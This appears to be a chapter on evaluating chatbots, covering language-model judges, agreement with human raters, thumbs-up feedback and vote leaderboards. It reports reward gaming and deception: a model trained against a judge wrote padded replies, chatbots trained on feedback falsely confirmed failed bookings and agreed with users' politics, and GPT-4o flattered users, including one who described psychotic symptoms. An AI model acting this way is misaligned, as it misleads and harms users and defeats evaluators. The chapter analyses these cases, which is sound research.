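A language model judge doesn't need a reference reply. From the context, it can recognise that "No, movies bore me. How about bowling?" turns down the friend's suggestion of a film and proposes something else. It can also match statements by meaning, such as "i like watching horror" and "i love watching scary movies". And it can read the whole conversation, including the user's side, which the pairwise contradiction detector of Nie and colleagues left out.

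Judges can also grade qualities that have no formula. In *Breakdowns in Conversational AI*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated a user who raises a morally awkward situation and becomes more difficult over five stages, from mild detachment to refusing to take responsibility. They used a judge, along with automatic measures of variety, to assess how well popular chatbots stayed sympathetic while giving ethical guidance. The chatbots failed more often as the user became more emotional. Some moralised rigidly, while others let their objections weaken. The researchers checked the judge against a small set of human ratings.

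### What judges leave open

A judge can assess only the text it is given. Gholami and colleagues used a judge to check whether an agent had met each of the user's three requests, and showed it only the part of the conversation that dealt with that request. In one conversation, an agent correctly reported the contents of a user's cryptocurrency wallet. When the user then asked for a breakdown, a second service returned an empty list, and the agent repeated the earlier figures. The judge wrongly concluded that the agent had invented these figures, because they came from a part of the conversation it had not been shown. The judge may still have been right to fail the agent, which had not explained why the two services disagreed.

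Bad instructions can also mislead a judge. In another conversation, the user asked what time it would be on the US west coast at 11:00 Central Time on 30 September. The conversion service ignored daylight saving time and returned 8:00. The agent corrected this to 9:00, but the judge failed it because the judge's instructions were to check answers against the services' output.

The developer also has to choose which question to ask the judge. One user wanted to know about the Samsung Galaxy S23, but the phone database returned a list of brands that stopped at Lenovo. GPT-5.4-mini said it couldn't find Samsung and told the user to try again. Claude Opus 4.8 explained that the database was unreliable and described the phone from its own knowledge. The table shows both models' results.

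| Agent | Quality score (0 to 1) | Requests met |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.925 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.600 | 3 of 3 |

The same model judged both columns. The quality rubrics reward an agent for staying close to what the services return, while the other column measures only whether the user got what they needed. Over all 2,620 conversations, GPT-5.4-mini had the best quality score of the nine agents but the second-lowest share of requests met. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of only 0.23, and with this many conversations, chance can't explain the difference.

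A language model judge also does not take part in the conversation it rates, so even if its ratings perfectly matched those of outside human raters, they might not reflect how the conversation felt to the person in it.

### Five agreement studies

Five studies from 2026, including *ToolTurns* and the test by Moore and colleagues, compare language-model judges with people on conversation or something close to it.

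*MultiTalk* (2026) tests speech models that play one named participant in a recording of a real conversation, usually a meeting. The recordings last 32.6 minutes on average. A program inserts the model's words into the transcript, and a judge scores them from 1 to 5 on qualities such as clarity, keeping track of who said what, and handling disagreement.

In *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, Zhang and Traum (2026) compared human replies with those of two chatbots playing invented characters. Two people and two language models rated each reply from 1 to 5 and ranked the three replies to each context.

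*LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with people as judges of customer-service conversations in retail and telecom. The ten measures analysed include safety, user experience and how many turns the agent needed to recover from an error.

| Study | What the judge assessed | Items | Human raters | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
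| *MultiTalk* | One speaker's part in a long conversation | 100 | Not stated | Spearman 0.90 and 0.85 (two judges) |
| Moore and colleagues | Type of conversational act | 60 replies | 1 | Kappa 0.75 for the exact label, 0.90 for pass or fail |
| Zhang and Traum | Overall quality of a reply | 60 replies to 20 contexts | 2 | Pearson 0.29 to 0.54 for ratings, 0.29 to 0.65 for rankings |
| Gholami and colleagues | Whether a request was met | Not stated | Not stated | Kappa 0.68 |
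| Gholami and colleagues | Five qualities of a conversation | Not stated | Not stated | Weighted kappa 0.53 |
| Singh and colleagues | Ten measures of customer service | 242 conversations | 3, but only 1 used | Pearson 0.91 and 0.94 in retail, 0.30 and 0.59 in telecom |

The figures in the last column measure different things, so they don't give a fair ranking of these studies. Kappa is based on how often labels match, and weighted kappa penalizes small disagreements less than large ones. Correlation ignores scale, so a judge that always gave twice the human score could still correlate perfectly with human judgement.

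Moore and colleagues found that their judge and one human annotator agreed on whether a reply passed in 57 of 60 cases. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 86 to 98 per cent. The researchers took more of the replies from tasks that models often fail, so the judge couldn't do well by passing everything. The judge and the annotator gave different labels to 13 replies, but for 10 of those the difference didn't affect the verdict. If a user asks what a chatbot meant, for instance, a paraphrase, a definition and an example all pass.

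In Zhang and Traum's study, the correlation between a person's ratings and a judge's ratings averaged 0.43 over the three sources of replies, about the same as the 0.44 between the two people. They describe the correlations between people and judges as very high, but a judge agreed with one person only about as well as the other person did, which isn't very well. The correlation for each source is based on 20 replies, so anything below about 0.44 could be chance, and the individual correlations range from 0.07 to 0.79. One of the two people was also an author of the study.

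The tests found no significant difference between judges and people, but with 20 contexts they could detect only a very large one. The judges still did better than the word-overlap metrics BLEU, ROUGE-L and F1, whose average correlations with the two people's ratings were between −0.01 and 0.19.

Singh and colleagues calculated the correlation between human and judge scores in an unusual way. They averaged each of the ten measures over the retail conversations, once for the human and once for the judge, and correlated the ten pairs of averages. A high correlation therefore means that measures with high human scores also have high judge scores, not that the judge can tell a good conversation from a bad one.

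One measure also inflates the retail correlations. Nine of the ten measures mostly lie between 0 and 1, but the number of turns needed to recover from an error averaged 2.5 for the human and about 2 for the judges, and a value that far from the rest strongly affects a correlation. Without this measure, the retail correlations calculated from the published averages fall from 0.91 and 0.94 to 0.70 and 0.76, while the telecom correlations change from 0.30 and 0.59 to 0.43 and 0.44. With nine points, a correlation has to be above about 0.67 to be distinguishable from zero. The judges still look better in retail than in telecom, but by less than when all ten measures are included.

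The human scores have problems too. Three annotators scored the conversations, but the comparison uses only one annotator's scores. Another annotator's retail averages can't serve as an independent check because they are identical in all three test conditions, although the conversations were different.

### How pooling raises a correlation

The 0.90 correlation in *MultiTalk* appears to come from pooling 20 conversations from each of five models. An invented example shows how pooling can affect a correlation.

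| Chatbot | Human ratings of four replies | Judge's ratings of the same replies |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2, 1, 2 |
| B | 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4, 5, 4, 5 |

Within each chatbot's replies, the judge's ratings don't correlate with the human ones. Over all eight replies, though, the Pearson correlation is 0.9 and the Spearman correlation is 0.8, because the judge rates B above A, as the humans do. This judge would help in choosing between the two chatbots but not in finding the best reply from either.

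The five models in *MultiTalk* all did badly, with final scores from 2.5 to 13.2 out of 100, while the people in the recordings scored 68.7. Even the best model's score corresponds to an average mark of about 1.5 on the scale from 1 to 5. A person and a judge model will easily agree that a model deserves the lowest mark if it hardly joins the discussion or talks nonsense. The human check covered only the models' conversations, so it doesn't show whether the judge can tell a decent contribution from an excellent one, which is the distinction most developers of current chatbots need.

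Weak chatbots made word overlap look good in the same way.

### Do concrete criteria and averages explain the differences?

The range of results suggests that language model judges agree with people when the criterion is concrete or the scores are averages, and agree less about subtle qualities of a single conversation. The five studies support part of this.

The results mostly fit the idea that agreement is higher on concrete criteria. Moore and colleagues asked for the most concrete judgement and got the highest kappa. Gholami and colleagues got 0.68 for whether a request was met and 0.53 for the five qualities. They used weighted kappa for the qualities, which gives partial credit for near misses, so a stricter statistic doesn't explain the lower figure.

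Even a criterion that sounds concrete can leave room for interpretation. When three annotators counted the turns an agent needed to recover from an error, their averages in one telecom condition were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9. The model judges often averaged less than one turn, which is impossible under the definition of recovery. Singh and colleagues think that a judge loses track of where the error began and where the repair ended.

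The gap between annotators and judges was even bigger on the measure of how safely the agent handled actions that can't be undone. In telecom, the annotators' averages ranged from 0.79 to 1.00, while both judges averaged about 0.2. This was partly because the rubric didn't make clear that in some calls, such as those about a locked SIM card, the safe action is to hand the caller to a human colleague. The judges sometimes treated the handover as a failure to finish the task. Agreement therefore seems to need instructions that allow only one reading. Moore and colleagues came close to this by defining every label and specifying which ones count as a pass.

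The evidence on averages is also mixed. In Zhang and Traum's study, individual ratings agreed only moderately, but the average ratings from people and from both judges ranked the three sources of replies in the same order.

| Source of replies | Average from people | Average from judges |
|---|---|---|
| Person in the recorded conversation | 3.85 | 4.08 |
| Basic chatbot | 2.83 | 2.60 |
| Chatbot that also retrieves stories | 2.45 | 2.40 |

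Mostly, they agreed that the recorded person was better than two weak chatbots. The difference between the chatbots was not statistically significant for either group.

In the telecom results, the judges' safety scores were a fifth of the human ones, even when averaged over about 120 conversations. Averaging can't remove this kind of bias.

In *MultiTalk*, the better judge's marks had a correlation of 0.85 with people's on general qualities such as clarity and relevance, and 0.89 on qualities specific to the speaker's role, such as helping a meeting reach a decision. This contradicts the idea that judges do worse on fine qualities, but the five models were so weak that the marks may reflect whether a model functioned at all more than the particular quality.

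People also agree less about subtle qualities than about obvious ones. A weighted kappa of 0.53 might therefore be as high as any grader could get, or it might be well below what a second person would get. Gholami and colleagues don't report how well two people agree on the same conversations, so we can't tell which. Zhang and Traum do, and their comparison is the most informative of the five, despite its small size.

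### Length, vagueness and a judge's own style

A judge may reward things that people care about less, or not at all. Gholami and colleagues provide some evidence on length. They had GPT-4o-mini grade the user's side of conversations, with some messages written by people and others by language models. After they removed 54 single-line human-written items, the human messages averaged 0.77 and the best simulated ones 0.85. For realism, the figures were 0.61 and 0.77, so the judge rated the simulated messages as more realistic than the human ones.

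The researchers attribute this partly to length, because the simulated users asked more follow-up questions and wrote more. The 54 one-line items support this explanation, since including them lowers the human average from 0.77 to 0.74, which means they averaged only about 0.37. But a single line can't show that a user follows up sensibly, so a low score may be fair. The two groups also talked to different assistants, so length can't explain the whole difference.

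People also like length, as their preference for BlenderBot's longer replies showed. Gholami and colleagues used one language model call to flag faulty user messages and another to rewrite them. When the fault was wordiness, a human annotator preferred the original, wordier message in 14 of 19 cases. A language model judge's preference for length is a bias only if it is stronger than people's, and to test that, researchers need ratings from both on the same conversations.

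Rubrics can also reward vagueness. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B scored almost the same when they played the part of users, at 0.858 and 0.862. Their messages were about equally long, but GPT-4o-mini's contained half as many names and other specific details. 43 per cent of its messages contained none, compared with 19 per cent of Qwen's. Gholami and colleagues suggest that a speaker who never mentions specific details can't be marked down for getting them wrong.

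GPT-4o-mini was also the judge, so another possible explanation is that it gave high marks to messages in its own style. This experiment can't separate the two explanations. The main comparison of agents shows no obvious favouritism. Its judge, GPT-OSS, was also one of the nine agents, and it ranked itself last for requests met and sixth for quality. But GPT-OSS often broke the rules for ending a turn, which lowered its results for reasons unconnected with style. A second judge would have shown whether GPT-OSS scored itself too highly.

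The choice of judge can change the score a great deal. In one retail condition, Singh and colleagues measured how many of the agent's requests for confirmation were needed. The human annotator's average was 0.48, while the published ratios imply averages of about 0.97 for GPT-4.1 and 0.25 for GPT-5. A developer who upgraded the judge from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 in the middle of a project could conclude that the chatbot had become much worse.

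In *MIRRORBENCH*, Hathidara, Yu and colleagues (2026) also found that scores depend on the judge. They tested how much six language models sounded like people when playing the user, using 795 conversations from four collections as the reference. Changing the judge sometimes changed the ranking of closely matched models.

They also found that some models with high marks for sounding human still used a less human range of vocabulary, particularly in conversations where the assistant asks the user to clarify a question. A judge that grades single conversations would miss this, as would raters who see one answer at a time, because neither can tell that a chatbot says much the same thing to everybody.

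When a judge compares two conversations, their order may affect its choice. Singh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which judges' choices depended on the position of the options and the wording of the prompt. Grading one conversation at a time avoids the effect of position but makes it harder to apply the scale consistently. They also cite a study of essay marking in which both people and language models ranked essays more reliably than they marked them against a fixed standard.

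### What the remedies achieve

The simplest remedy for order bias is to ask the judge twice, with the options swapped. Suppose a judge picks speaker A 75 per cent of the time when A comes first and 45 per cent of the time when A comes second. The average, 60 per cent, is a fair estimate of the judge's preference without the effect of position. If the two answers for a single pair contradict each other, the judge has shown no consistent preference, and the pair is scored as a tie.

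Other remedies limit what can influence the verdict. *MultiTalk* replaced speakers' names with letters, told the judge to use only the target speaker's lines as evidence, and split the grading over six calls so that each call covered only a few qualities. It doesn't report how much each measure helped.

Developers can also use ordinary code for cases that need no judgement. Gholami and colleagues automatically failed any request for which the outside services had returned descriptions of themselves and no data. This rule decided 20 of 70,740 cases and the judge decided the rest, so the results still depended on the judge's reliability.

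Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. The two judges in *MultiTalk* had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with each other, and Zhang and Traum's two had an average Pearson correlation of 0.50. But agreement between judges is not evidence that they are right. On telecom safety, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.20 and GPT-5 averaged 0.19, while the human annotator averaged 0.99, so combining the two judges would have given a more stable score that was still wrong.

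Hathidara and colleagues run their judges on comparisons between two humans and between two simulators, to put the other scores in context. If a judge gave real people's messages only 0.80 for sounding human, a simulator's 0.78 would be nearly as good as it could get, though it would look like a clear failure without that comparison.

A biased evaluator can also be useful for comparing two versions of the same thing, because a constant error affects both equally and cancels out. Gholami and colleagues had a program count faults in users' messages before and after rewriting, with the earlier conversation unchanged. The count fell from 335 to 197 over 536 messages, and a person who didn't know which version was which preferred the rewritten one in 76 of 120 pairs. The program was still a poor guide to quality, since it picked a better version in only 47 of those pairs.

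A judge's bias doesn't cancel out when comparing two versions of a system if the change between them triggers the bias. If the rewriting had made messages longer, an evaluator that favoured length would have reported an improvement whether or not there was one. So developers should be most suspicious of a judge when a new version differs from the old one in length or style.

### Fitting a judge to human ratings

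Another approach uses human ratings to correct the judge. Singh and colleagues propose a straight-line correction for each measure:

corrected score = α × judge's score + β

The developer has people rate some conversations, then chooses α and β to bring the corrected scores as close as possible to the human ratings. This works well for a judge that is consistently too generous. For user experience, the human averages were 0.44 to 0.56 times the judges' averages, for both judges, in both industries and all three conditions. Halving a judge's scores would therefore bring its average close to the human average.

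The correction works less well when the relationship between human and model scores changes. For the share of confirmations that were needed, the human average in telecom was 2.1 times GPT-5's in one condition and 4.3 times in another. A developer who fitted the correction in the first condition and applied it in the second would get about half the human score. The conditions differed only in what the agent knew about the user, something developers often change. Human ratings of one version of a chatbot may therefore not be enough to correct the scores of the next, a problem that ADEM also had with unfamiliar chatbots.

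A straight-line correction with a positive slope α can fix a judge's scale, but it never changes which of two conversations scores higher. If the judge's scores for individual conversations are unrelated to people's, the best-fitting line has an α of zero and gives every conversation the average human score. The corrected scores would then be right on average but couldn't show which conversations are bad.

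Human ratings can also determine how much each quality counts. Gholami and colleagues chose their own weights: 0.3 for correctness, 0.2 each for consistency, relevance and efficiency, and 0.1 for adaptability, which is how well the agent handles corrections and unclear requests. We can use their published averages to calculate how closely the ranking of the nine agents by each quality matches their ranking by requests met.

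| Quality | Weight | Spearman correlation with requests met |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Adaptability | 0.1 | 0.58 |
| Relevance | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Efficiency | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Consistency | 0.2 | −0.12 |

If the goal is to meet requests, adaptability deserves more weight and consistency less. The nine agents contradicted themselves so rarely that their average consistency scores all lie between 0.84 and 0.92, which barely separates them. But nine agents are too few to fit five weights, and none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero. The labels for requests met also came from the same judge model, so weights fitted to them would reproduce that model's scoring. Fitting the weights properly requires labels from people.

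Those labels take time to produce. Singh and colleagues' annotators took 24 to 36 minutes to assess each conversation, which amounts to 10 to 15 per working day, so one person would need 16 to 24 working days to assess all 242. For measures on which people disagree, such as the number of turns to recovery, a developer would also need several annotators, because a correction fitted to one annotator's labels would reproduce that person's way of counting.

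## What happens when a score becomes the target

The hardest test of a score is to train a chatbot to raise it and then ask people to judge the new replies. The ConvAI2 organisers wrote by hand a single reply that, used every time, beat every entrant on F1, but a training program can find such replies by itself.

### A small model trained to please a judge

Gandhi and colleagues tested this directly in January 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an assistant model with 3 billion parameters, to reply as a person would. For training data, they cut the everyday conversations in DailyDialog at every turn to get about 76,000 contexts, each paired with the reply that came next.

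Some versions of the model learned from a judge's scores. The model wrote 16 replies to each context, and the judge compared each one with the real reply, giving one score for having the same meaning and another for keeping all the information, each between 0 and 1. Training then made the replies with above-average scores more likely. Other versions learned only to give the real reply a higher probability. The researchers trained both kinds with and without reasoning, which is text that the model writes before its reply.

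Two annotators then compared each model's replies with the real ones in 100 contexts, without knowing which was which, and picked the more appropriate reply or declared a tie. A model that replied as well as people do would win half the time.

| Version | Judge's marks at the end (out of 2) | Average log-probability of real replies | Comparisons won against the real reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | −3.56 | 36.5% |
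| Trained on the judge's marks | about 1.4 | −4.4 | 0% |
| Trained on the judge's marks, with reasoning | about 1.8 | −10.2 | 0% |
| Trained on real replies | – | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Trained on real replies, with reasoning | – | −1.24 | 49.75% |

The judge's scores rose steadily during training, but the annotators never preferred the result. If the log-probabilities are averages per token, perplexity on real replies rose from about 35 to 81 without reasoning and to about 27,000 with it. The zeros in the last column show that the replies got worse. The rise in perplexity alone wouldn't show this, because training on human preferences also raises perplexity and people like the result.

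The judge-trained models wrote very long replies, confirmed details that nobody had questioned, asked needless questions, repeated recent turns word for word, and put several alternative replies in brackets. These habits make sense because a reply that covers more ground is more likely to include whatever the real reply said, and the completeness score doesn't fall if the reply also contains a lot of other material. When the researchers filtered out the simpler tricks and added a reward based on length, other tricks appeared.

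The researchers had already compared the judges' marks with people's. On 50 samples, even the strongest judge they tried, Claude Opus 4.5, agreed only weakly with people about a reply's intention (a correlation of 0.34) and style (0.35). Its correlations for meaning and completeness were above 0.5, so the researchers kept those two marks and dropped the others. The correlations supported that choice, but it meant that nothing in the reward penalised a monologue in answer to a casual question.

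Claude was also too expensive to use during training, so the judge was another copy of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its marks had a correlation above 0.5 with Claude's on 100 samples, but that does little to guarantee that Qwen agrees with people. If Claude has a correlation of 0.5 with people and Qwen has a correlation of 0.5 with Claude, the correlation between Qwen and people could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. The tricks also worked less well on Claude than on Qwen, so the two judges agreed less on replies that the model had learned to write for Qwen than on ordinary replies.

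### Rewarding reasoning that predicts what people say

Training on real replies is simple without reasoning, because the program only has to raise the probability of each token the person wrote. Adding reasoning is harder, since a recording contains what people said but not what they thought. Gandhi and colleagues did this without a judge by having the model write 16 different thoughts for each context and measuring how probable the real reply was after each one. The program then made a thought more likely if the real reply was more probable after it than after the other thoughts. It also trained the model to give the real reply a higher probability after each thought.

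This training raises the average, over the thoughts, of the logarithm of the real reply's probability. Suppose the model has two equally likely thoughts, and the real reply has a probability of 0.20 after one and 0.02 after the other. Its overall probability is 0.11, which has a logarithm of −2.21, while the average of the two logarithms is −2.76. The average can never exceed the logarithm of the overall probability, which is the figure that matters, so raising the average raises a lower bound on that figure. The training uses the average because training directly on the overall probability is unstable.

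In one context, a speaker's cat has run away and the speaker still hopes she will return. The version trained with reasoning said it was sorry and that it had a cat too. The version trained without reasoning asked where the cat had gone, although the conversation had already covered this.

The gap in win rate between those two versions is five judgements out of 200, so it could easily be chance. The improvement over the untrained model is probably real, though 100 contexts and two annotators are too few to measure it precisely. The complete failure of the judge-trained versions is too large to be luck, but it comes from one small model and a judge no bigger than the model it was grading. Developers often use much stronger judges, which should be harder to exploit, but the experiment doesn't show how much harder.

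Likelihood, the probability a model gives to human text, has some merit as a training target. A major weakness of perplexity, which is calculated from likelihood, is that it ignores the chatbot's own replies. During training this is a strength, because the model can't raise its score by writing anything. It can do so only by getting better at predicting what people wrote or by memorising the training conversations, which developers can detect by testing it on conversations they have held back.

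This doesn't make perplexity a measure of quality. Likelihood worked here because the goal was to talk like the people in DailyDialog, and a perfect imitation would win only half of its comparisons against them. But someone who asks an assistant for help with a tax form wants a better answer than most people could give, and a model that accurately predicted most people's answers would often say it didn't know.

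### Thumbs up and the flattering chatbot

A company with a chatbot in use gets a constant supply of human judgements without paying raters. Users click thumbs up or thumbs down, choose between two replies, continue the conversation or stop, and come back the next day or don't. A chatbot can do better on any of these signals without becoming more helpful.

A chatbot can score higher with human judges by agreeing with the user. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analyses human choices between replies, of the kind used to train assistants. A single feature of a reply changed its chance of being chosen by at most about 6 percentage points, and matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the most predictive features. An effect of that size would barely change a ranking of finished chatbots, but training can magnify it by repeatedly pushing the model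 towards agreement. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen, so training on such choices doesn't push only towards flattery.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), researchers trained chatbots on user feedback in several test settings. In one, the chatbot's booking tool returned an error. After training, the chatbot told users their bookings had succeeded, or subtly discouraged them from booking at all, because both led to better feedback in the short term. A test that checked the booking database would have caught the false confirmations. In another setting, the chatbot learned to infer a user's political opinion from the question and to agree strongly with it, even on harmful issues.

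OpenAI had a milder form of the problem with ChatGPT, a widely used product. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had started flattering users. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* collects some of the reported replies. When one user said they had stopped taking medication and could hear radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them for "speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Another user reported that, after an hour's conversation, ChatGPT insisted they were a divine messenger.

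OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The balance between these signals shapes the model's behaviour. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

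The update went through several kinds of test before release:

- Automatic tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good.
- In a trial on a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model.
- Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, although their concern was mostly tone and style, and nobody specifically reported flattery.
- No test in the release process measured flattery, though OpenAI had research under way on related problems.

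OpenAI had to choose between the experts' unease and the positive numbers, and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision.

The trial on users was a weaker check than it looked because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the update had trained the model on those same clicks. A model that had learned to earn approval by flattering people would also earn more of it in the trial. The independent evidence came from the experts.

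In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Neither of OpenAI's accounts includes an experiment that removes only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, so how much of the flattery came from that signal is unknown. OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery, let some volunteers try models before release, and block a release over qualitative warnings even when user trials look good.

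Some users wanted that kind of warmth, though. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. Fortune (2026) reports that 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT users still chose it every day, which could be about 100,000 people, and that many of them objected. They said its replacement, GPT-5.2, didn't connect with them in the same way, partly because of new safeguards against the kind of attachment they had formed. Their daily choices showed that they preferred the older model, but not whether it was good for them.

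### Approval now and regret later

The best way to find out how well a thumbs-up measures a good conversation is to compare it with what the same people think later. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this, using over 500,000 conversations in which users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A language model sorted the conversations by whether Claude's behaviour could distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over their decisions. Examples from ordinary use include confirming a user's belief that the government was watching them, declaring a user's partner a narcissist, and writing a break-up message for the user to send word for word.

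Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. The researchers then looked for signs that the harm had happened. When users had acted on Claude's judgements or sent its messages, often with remarks such as "I regretted it instantly", the share of thumbs-up was well below average. But it was above average when users had come to believe something false, and most of those users were still convinced. Users can therefore mark down a mistake they have noticed, but they approve of a chatbot that has successfully misled them.

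The evidence is limited because users choose whether to click, and each click rates the whole conversation. The researchers also can't say how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. The sorting model's label was within one level of the human label over 95 per cent of the time, but this is a lenient test with only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe). A model that always output "mild" would be within one level on every conversation that people hadn't labelled severe.

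Anthropic's own training signal, a preference model trained to score replies for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, did better than the raw clicks. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit this behaviour, sampled up to 32 replies to each, and picked the reply the model scored highest. Picking from more replies didn't much change how often the chosen reply was harmful, so the preference model didn't reward the behaviour as the clicks did, but it didn't discourage it either.

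### Long conversations and return visits

Conversation length is easy to measure but hard to interpret. A user might send ten messages because they are enjoying the conversation or because the first nine answers were wrong. A chatbot can also lengthen a conversation by ending each reply with a question or an offer.

According to The Decoder, a technology news site, The Information reported that OpenAI had begun to let engagement figures influence the last stage of ChatGPT's training, to get people to log in daily rather than weekly or monthly. As a result, ChatGPT often followed an answer with several suggestions for what to ask next. This is a second-hand report about internal decisions. Such suggestions can be useful, but a count of messages or logins would rise whether they were useful or merely hard to ignore.

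Research on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, gives a reason not to treat use as a measure of benefit. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) follows users over time and controls for their earlier well-being. People who used the chatbots more intensively at the start tended to keep doing so, and those who kept doing so had slightly lower well-being later. Through this route, initial use one standard deviation above average predicted later well-being only about 0.03 standard deviations lower. The results were only just statistically significant, and early use had no significant direct link to later well-being. The study is weak evidence that companion chatbots harm people, but if heavy use were a sign of benefit, it should have been associated with higher well-being.

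### What public leaderboards reward

Developers also compete for votes in public. On Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena.ai, a visitor writes a message, two unnamed chatbots answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* that OpenAI's chief executive sent staff a memo in late 2025 calling for "better use of user signals" and saying the company should be at the top of leaderboards like Arena's.

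The site turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which finds the set of ratings that best accounts for who beat whom. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and a lead of 100 points means winning 64 per cent of votes. Because visitors tend to prefer longer and more heavily formatted answers, the site also publishes ratings with "style control", which adds a term to the model:

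ln(odds that A beats B) = (rating of A − rating of B) × ln 10 / 400 + γ × (difference in style)

The constant γ is estimated from the votes. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that style control has been the site's default since May 2025, and that the site's published value of γ for length was 0.249 in 2024. At that value, one standard deviation of extra length was worth about 43 rating points. If a chatbot led another by 100 points and its answers were regularly one standard deviation longer, its adjusted lead would be about 57 points, and it would win 58 per cent of votes between answers of the same length. The values for headings, lists and bold text were much smaller.

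Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied the same method to 137,293 French votes from Compar:IA, a leaderboard run by the French government. They compared answers from 116 chatbots, counting only the text that the user had seen before voting. One standard deviation more bold text went with 27 per cent higher odds of winning when they considered bold text alone. This fell to 19 per cent once they allowed for other formatting, and to 11 per cent once they also allowed for length and language. With odds 11 per cent higher, the answer with more bold text would win 52.6 per cent of otherwise even contests. Greater length went with 8 per cent higher odds in the full model.

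Variety of vocabulary, measured as the average share of different words in each run of 50, had the biggest positive effect in the full model, at 17 per cent. This effect was separate from formatting, and Arena.ai's correction doesn't account for vocabulary variety. A developer who trained a chatbot to win votes could therefore improve its adjusted rating through any feature the correction leaves out, such as agreeing with the user.

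Correcting for style can change a ranking greatly. On the live French leaderboard in July 2026, GPT-5.3 rose from 47th on raw votes to 1st after correction, while Mistral Medium fell from 2nd to 28th. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that the corrected order isn't shown to be right just because many people would find it more plausible. They compared both rankings with seven tests of ability in subjects such as science, mathematics and coding. The raw ranking agreed slightly better with all seven, but none of the differences was statistically reliable.

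One explanation is that people prefer bold text and long answers regardless of content, in which case the correction removes a bias. Another is that better chatbots organise their answers better and leave less out, in which case the correction removes some of what makes them better. The French data favour the second explanation for at least part of the effect of length. Extra length went with 45 per cent higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6 per cent among longer ones. Very short answers often leave something out, so adding to them helps. The researchers recommend publishing both rankings, and testing the same answers with and without formatting to separate the two explanations.

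These leaderboards are also a poor guide to whole conversations. In 89 per cent of the French votes, the user had sent only one message. When formatting was analysed alone, bold text raised the odds of winning by 30 per cent in those votes but by only 7 per cent after two or more messages. The effects of length and vocabulary differed much less between the two groups. Users choose whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations probably differ in other ways. People may also react more strongly to length when they see two answers side by side, as they did in Smith and colleagues' comparison of rating methods.

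### Training on the votes themselves

Huang and colleagues ran the missing experiment in October 2026 by giving developers the votes and asking people to judge the next version. The developers were ten AI agents, including GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each had six days to turn the same base model into an assistant, choosing its own data and training methods. Visitors to an AI conference and a website then voted on the results. Each agent received the 213 to 276 comparisons involving its own model and had three more days to improve it before a new round of votes. In both rounds, people also compared the models with a fixed reference, NVIDIA's official assistant version of the same base model.

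In the first round, the longer answer won 72 per cent of the votes that had a winner. It won 57 per cent when the two answers were nearly the same length and 81 per cent when one was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. The researchers didn't tell the agents this, but several noticed. One concluded that length was "the only lever" on votes and adjusted its model's instructions and training answers accordingly. Another trained a reward model to choose among versions, and by the agent's own measurement, the reward model predicted votes about as well as answer length did.

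After correction for style, eight of the ten models closed some of the gap to NVIDIA's model. The table shows four of the ten. Ability is how far a model had moved from the base model's score (0) to NVIDIA's (100), taken as the median over twelve tests.

| Agent that trained the model | Median answer length, in tokens | Change in rating relative to NVIDIA's model | Change in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
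| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61, then 508 | +172 | +4 |
| Step 5 Preview | 326, then 322 | +98 | +1 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | longer than before | +68 | −18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 519, then 305 | +6 | +11 |

The model whose answers became eight times as long gained the most in votes. On uncorrected ratings, it went from about 386 points behind NVIDIA's model to 81 behind, a gain of about 305, and style control reduced that gain to 172. Some of the remaining gain probably reflects real improvement, since a fifth of the model's original answers were under 150 characters, too short for many questions. Step's model gained 98 points without its answers getting longer, so the votes were useful for more than learning to write at length. According to their records, the agents also fixed answers that broke off early, needless refusals and repetition.

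Across all ten models, the change in human ratings and the change in ability were unrelated, with a Spearman correlation of −0.19. Part of MiniMax's drop in ability occurred because many of its answers no longer ended in the format the automatic tests required, so MiniMax lost less ability than the 18-point drop suggests. Each agent ran only once, and the second round had about 1,100 usable votes spread over eleven models. Three extra days of training would have changed the models even without the votes, so the study can't isolate the effect of human feedback.

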